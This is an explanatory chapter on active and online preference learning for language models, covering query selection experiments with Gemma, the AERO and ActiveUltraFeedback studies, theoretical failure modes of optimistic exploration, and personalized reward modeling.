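To teach a language model, a person compares two responses to the same prompt instead of two segments. In some ways this is easier than robot control. The model can write as many responses as the designer wants, and it doesn't have to learn how an environment works. The task usually ends after one response, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response is best, whereas on the robot's grid, adding a constant to the reward of every move made the robot avoid the goal.

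Pretraining also supplies the reward model's features. Before a language model predicts the next word, it turns the text into a list of numbers that already reflect much of its content and style. A designer can build a reward model by adding a small network, called a head, that converts this list into a score. A robot's reward network, by contrast, usually has to learn its features from scratch.

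However, prompts vary much more than a single robot's tasks. A person's choice between two poems may reveal little about what they want from a computer program, so a general-purpose model may still need answers to many preference queries.

### The experiment with Gemma

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma. They used 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding, science and mathematics, with one query per prompt and 64 queries per batch. They tuned the settings on another 1,000 prompts and ran the final test on 1,000 more.

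The simulated teacher that answered the queries was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. Its answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it sometimes made mistakes on close pairs. Asghari and colleagues chose a large model so that its preferences would be too complex for the 9-billion-parameter model to represent easily. They measured success by the win rate, the average probability that the teacher prefers the trained model's response to the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

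They compared four algorithms:

- **Offline training** collects all the answers about responses from the original model, then fits a reward model, and then trains the language model.
- **Periodic training** stops after every 400 batches (25,600 answers) to retrain both models from scratch on all the answers so far. The retrained language model writes the responses for the next round.
- **Online training** updates both models after every batch. The language model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the teacher compares two of them, picked at random.
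- **Information-directed exploration** works like online training but chooses which two of the sixteen responses the teacher compares.

In all four, the reward model converts each pair of responses into a training signal for the language model. For response A in a comparison with B, the two online algorithms use

signal = P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε.

A positive signal makes the language model more likely to write A, and a negative one less likely. Suppose the reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning. Without ε, the signal is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. An ε of 0.05 raises them to +0.25 and −0.15. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a running average of its recent versions.

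Asghari and colleagues call this small positive term an affirmative nudge. Without it, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or training more slowly gave worse results than adding the nudge. They don't explain why it works. One possible reason is that making a response less likely doesn't determine what the model will write instead, which could be worse.

The online algorithms also train the language model on pairs that the teacher never sees. For each prompt in a batch, they add the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. They then take 64 more prompts and use two such pairs from each, without querying the teacher. A batch of 64 answers from the teacher can therefore provide 256 training pairs. This approach resembles SURF's pseudo-labeling and requires a separate reward model. When Asghari and colleagues tried to train the language model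 directly on the teacher's answers, the results weren't competitive.

### Choosing the pair

Information-directed exploration estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of 100 heads. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one fixed at its random starting weights and one trained on the answers. Because the fixed networks differ, the heads' predictions continue to vary for kinds of response that no answer has covered.

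The robot experiments used ensembles of about five to seven separate networks. Here, all the heads share one large language model, so the algorithm processes each response once and then runs 100 small calculations. The heads and the rest of the uncertainty model add less than 5% to the number of parameters. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ways of estimating uncertainty and found no single best one, so other methods might work better in some cases.

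Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the teacher will prefer the first response. The algorithm then selects the pair whose probabilities vary most across heads, and the teacher is queried about that pair. This method uses ensemble disagreement, measured on probabilities instead of votes.

In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The heads' predictions differed least for the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They differed most for "positive" and "Neutral.", a pair that a person could also judge easily.

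With fewer than 20,000 answers, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This more than tenfold reduction may not hold for other teachers, because the simulated teacher used here follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, whereas the votes on Chatbot Arena depart from it slightly.

### Online updating or better questions?

The tenfold reduction in labels combines the effects of online training and query selection. Asghari and colleagues describe both effects as large but give a ratio only for the two together. The factors multiply, so if online training alone had reduced the labels from 200,000 to 50,000, query selection would have contributed the remaining factor of 2.5.

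Moving from offline to online training changes several things besides the timing of the updates, including the nudge and the extra prompts. Moving from online training to information-directed exploration is a cleaner test of query selection. It requires a larger reward head, but a larger head alone didn't improve the other algorithms.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (November 2026) give numbers for a similar comparison in *AERO*. Their baseline is an online version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on the teacher's answers without a separate reward model. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and the teacher compares them. SEA (2024) and their own method, AERO, use an ensemble of reward models to choose the queries.

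AERO generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picks the best one. If the picks are split, the teacher compares one model's pick with the response whose ranking against it the models disagree on most. If the models mostly agree, AERO labels a pair itself. It sets the threshold for agreement separately for each batch and discards pairs to which the individual reward models give nearly even odds. AERO trains the reward models only on the teacher's answers, so they don't reinforce their own errors.

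The table shows the win rate (%), corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model is the judge. The number of queries is in brackets.

| Language model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
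| Llama, 8 billion | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

On the largest model, SEA matched the baseline's final score with about a quarter as many queries (9,300), and AERO with about a sixth as many (6,600). These figures come from a single run. On the smallest model, the final scores of SEA and AERO are too close to tell which method did better.

Better questions explain only part of these savings. Both methods also train on pairs that they label themselves, and both have a separate reward model, which the baseline lacks. Singhal and colleagues tested one part of query selection by choosing the same share of prompts at random to send to the teacher. Random selection gave a lower win rate in all three runs, so choosing prompts by disagreement helped. Their simulated teacher never made mistakes, which probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be with people.

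### A test in which random queries did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from query selection. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, with several judges as teachers. Selected queries didn't consistently lead to higher win rates than random ones, and each round of queries and training took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a pretrained model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to teach it well.

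However, they tested only one selection rule. It first picks the prompts for which the language model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest reward gap according to the model itself. The model already scores one response in each of these pairs much higher than the other, so asking which is better may add little information. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this rule than against choosing by ensemble disagreement.

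Selecting queries did help prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model to avoid harmful responses, random queries lowered its accuracy on standard tests by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, mainly because some runs failed badly. Selected queries left accuracy almost unchanged.

The same study also shows that a win rate can be misleading. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons even though their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate with the same simulated teacher that had answered the queries. Their win rate therefore measures how well the model learned the teacher's preferences, but not whether people would like its responses or whether it lost other abilities.

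### Pairs for learning and pairs for training

With DPO, the answers train the language model directly, so the most informative pair may not be the most useful one.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on responses from 30 language models, with another language model as the teacher. An ensemble gave a lower and an upper estimate of the probability that the teacher would prefer one response to the other. If these estimates are 30% and 70% for one pair, and 80% and 95% for another, a rule based purely on uncertainty chooses the first pair because its range is wider. The paper's DeltaUCB rule chooses the second because its upper estimate is higher.

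DeltaUCB and a related rule both favour large predicted gaps in quality between two responses. They consistently produced better datasets than the older rules, both for fine-tuning language models and for training reward models. Their datasets needed as little as one-sixth of the annotations to match those built by fixed rules. A likely reason is that a pair with one clearly better response indicates more clearly how the language model should change.

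Information-directed exploration selects pairs separately for the two purposes. It queries the pair on which the heads disagree most, but also trains the language model on the pairs with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. This may be one reason choosing queries by uncertainty worked well there.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their algorithm would match a billion offline labels with one million, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

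win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each algorithm, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The constant b determines how quickly the remaining losses disappear as labels are added. If b is larger for one algorithm than for the other, its advantage keeps growing.

Small errors in the fitted curves would change the predicted gain a lot. If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training for the gain to reach 1,000 at a million. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain would be about 230, and if it were 1.5, about 70. The experiment used 200,000 training prompts, so the prediction extrapolates to five times that number for information-directed exploration and 5,000 times for offline training. It also assumes that both win rates would eventually approach 100%.

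The theorem of Chaudhuri and colleagues is another reason for caution. It shows that better selection from a fixed pool saves only a constant factor when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A gain that keeps growing would have to come from outside those assumptions. It may arise because the online algorithm's responses improve as it learns, while the offline algorithm keeps using queries about responses from the original model.

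Asghari and colleagues report that earlier active methods for language models reduced the number of labels by a factor of 2 to 5, with a narrower range of prompts. In one of these earlier studies, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reached high performance with far fewer queries, but they trained only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

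These factors depend on the baseline, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A method that needs a quarter as many labels as passive online training could be as label-efficient as one that needs a tenth as many as offline training.

### How exploration can fail

Theory shows that online algorithms can also waste queries. Several recent algorithms are optimistic, meaning they favour responses whose reward is uncertain but could be high. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so these algorithms measure each response against a baseline. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that this approach can fail in two ways.

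Suppose response A is worth 1 and the only other possible responses, B and C, are worth 0. The baseline mostly consists of A, so an optimistic algorithm that hasn't yet tried A has uncertain estimates of how B and C compare with it. This uncertainty makes the language model write B and C more often. If the model writes both responses in every query, the teacher keeps comparing B with C, and the algorithm never gets evidence that A is better.

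Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, this continues for exp(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the highest reward the algorithm considers possible and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

One remedy is to compare each new response with one from the original model. But if the original model nearly always writes poor responses, the new response will nearly always win, so the algorithm learns that its new responses are better than the old ones but not which new response is best.

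Li and Yan therefore compare a response from the current version of the model with one from the previous version. Both improve over time, so the comparisons remain informative. After T rounds, the cumulative regret of their algorithm grows like

T^((β + 1)/(β + 2)).

Halving the average regret takes about four times as many rounds when β is close to zero, and eight times as many when β is 1. The earlier algorithms' guarantees improve faster with T, but they contain a factor that grows exponentially with r/β, which the new algorithm's guarantee does not.

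The proof covers only a fixed list of responses without prompts, and the bound grows with a power of the number of responses. A language model can generate an enormous number of them, so the guarantee doesn't explain the results with Gemma. The proof does suggest a possible weakness in information-directed exploration, which selects responses whose differences are uncertain, but only from sixteen candidates generated by the current model. If the model has stopped generating a response, no selection rule can include it in a query.

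A later theoretical paper, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), refines the optimistic approach by replacing a uniform exploration bonus with one calculated from the data collected so far.

### Two weights for each user

The methods above learn one reward for everyone. Learning what an individual wants is harder, because few users will answer thousands of queries. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, address this with Meta Reward Modeling, which gives each user a weighted sum of shared base rewards:

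reward for user u = w₁ φ₁(response) + w₂ φ₂(response).

The algorithm learns the base rewards φ₁ and φ₂ from many users' answers, using features from a pretrained reward model. All users share these base rewards, and only the two weights differ between users. The starting weights come from the two-level MAML update that Hejna and Sadigh used, with each user treated as a task. For a new user, the algorithm adjusts these weights to fit the first few answers.

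An ordinary average over users would favour those with common preferences. Cai and colleagues therefore give more weight to users whose answers the adapted model predicts badly:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(loss − τ)/0.5)),

where τ is the median loss in the current batch of users. If τ is 0.6, a user with a loss of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.60 and one with a loss of 0.4 gets 0.40, so the first counts one and a half times as much.

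They tested the method on two datasets of human choices. PRISM contains conversations between 1,287 users and language models, with an average of six per user. Reddit TLDR contains comparisons of summaries by 40 users. In each dataset, half of the users provided the training data and the other half served as new users. Each new user contributed about three conversations in PRISM or 50 answers in Reddit TLDR before the test. The table shows the percentage of new users' remaining choices that each method predicted correctly.

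| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 answers from each earlier user | Reddit, 150 answers from each earlier user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One retrained model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| A code for each user | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| A written persona for each user | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Weights learned separately for each user | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
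| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

Meta Reward Modeling was the most accurate in every test, but the differences were small. Most of the other methods used the older features, so the second-to-last row is the fairer comparison. In that row, Meta Reward Modeling is 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate than a single model for everyone.

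Cai and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. Without meta-learning, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%. It was 63.8% when they adapted a single network for each user instead of the weights of two base rewards, and 64.5% without the extra emphasis on difficult users.

For the worst-predicted tenth of new users, accuracy was 37.9%, lower than random guessing would achieve. Much of this may be due to chance, because each user had few test pairs. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each had ten test pairs, the worst-predicted tenth would still average about 37%. The emphasis on difficult users raised the measured accuracy for the worst tenth by only 0.7 points.

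### Why a few weights need few answers

Learning two weights for each user resembles the driving task with four hand-made features. By the halving formula, about 13 perfect, well-chosen answers would be enough to estimate both weights to within 1% of their range. The designer no longer has to choose the features, because earlier users' answers determine what the base rewards measure.

In the smaller Reddit TLDR setting, those earlier answers totaled only 2,000 (100 from each of 20 users), compared with 1.5 million for Hejna and Sadigh's robot tasks. But the 2,000 excludes the data used to train the language model and the pretrained reward model.

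Since 50 answers should be plenty to estimate two weights, the small gain in accuracy probably has other causes. Users may have similar preferences or answer inconsistently, or the base rewards may not capture how users differ. Using more than two base rewards didn't noticeably help.

The queries in these tests weren't chosen for how informative they were, and Cai and colleagues suggest active questioning as a next step. They also measured only how well the reward models predicted choices and didn't train a language model on the rewards, so it is unknown whether users would notice the effect of one more correct prediction in a hundred.

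### Five questions for a new user

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, ask new users directly what they want in a response, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions. The user gives a rating from 1 to 5 or states no preference. With six possible answers, one question can provide up to 2.6 bits, so these questions aren't equivalent to preference queries.

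The CAPE method first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It then describes a new user by a few hidden numbers or a type, and updates its estimate of these by Bayes' rule after each answer. This lets it predict preferences it never asked about. Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal. Among casual users, 90% want a conversational tone and 90% want jokes, while among formal users each figure is 10%. If a new user asks for a conversational tone, the probability that they are casual rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability that they want jokes rises from 50% to 82%.

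CAPE chooses the next question using either information gain about the hidden description or the uncertainty of each answer, whichever worked better in preliminary tests on that subject. The belief model has about 12,000 parameters. A separate language model, GPT-4.1, writes the response for the predicted profile.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. They used 100 problems in each subject and 50 users per problem, and held out a fifth of the problems for testing. CAPE could ask five questions about 15 criteria, of which a typical user cared about two to four. In the table, a response written without any information about the user scores 0, and one written with the user's full profile scores 100.

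| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask useful questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Language model trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions than the model trained by reinforcement learning. But in three subjects, that model did worse than using the average profile without asking any questions. Compared with the average profile, CAPE's five questions raised the score by about five points on average.

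This improvement depended on the learned connections between preferences. Without them, the score stayed close to that of the average profile even as the number of questions increased. Choosing the questions carefully mattered much less, since five chosen questions worked as well as six random ones.
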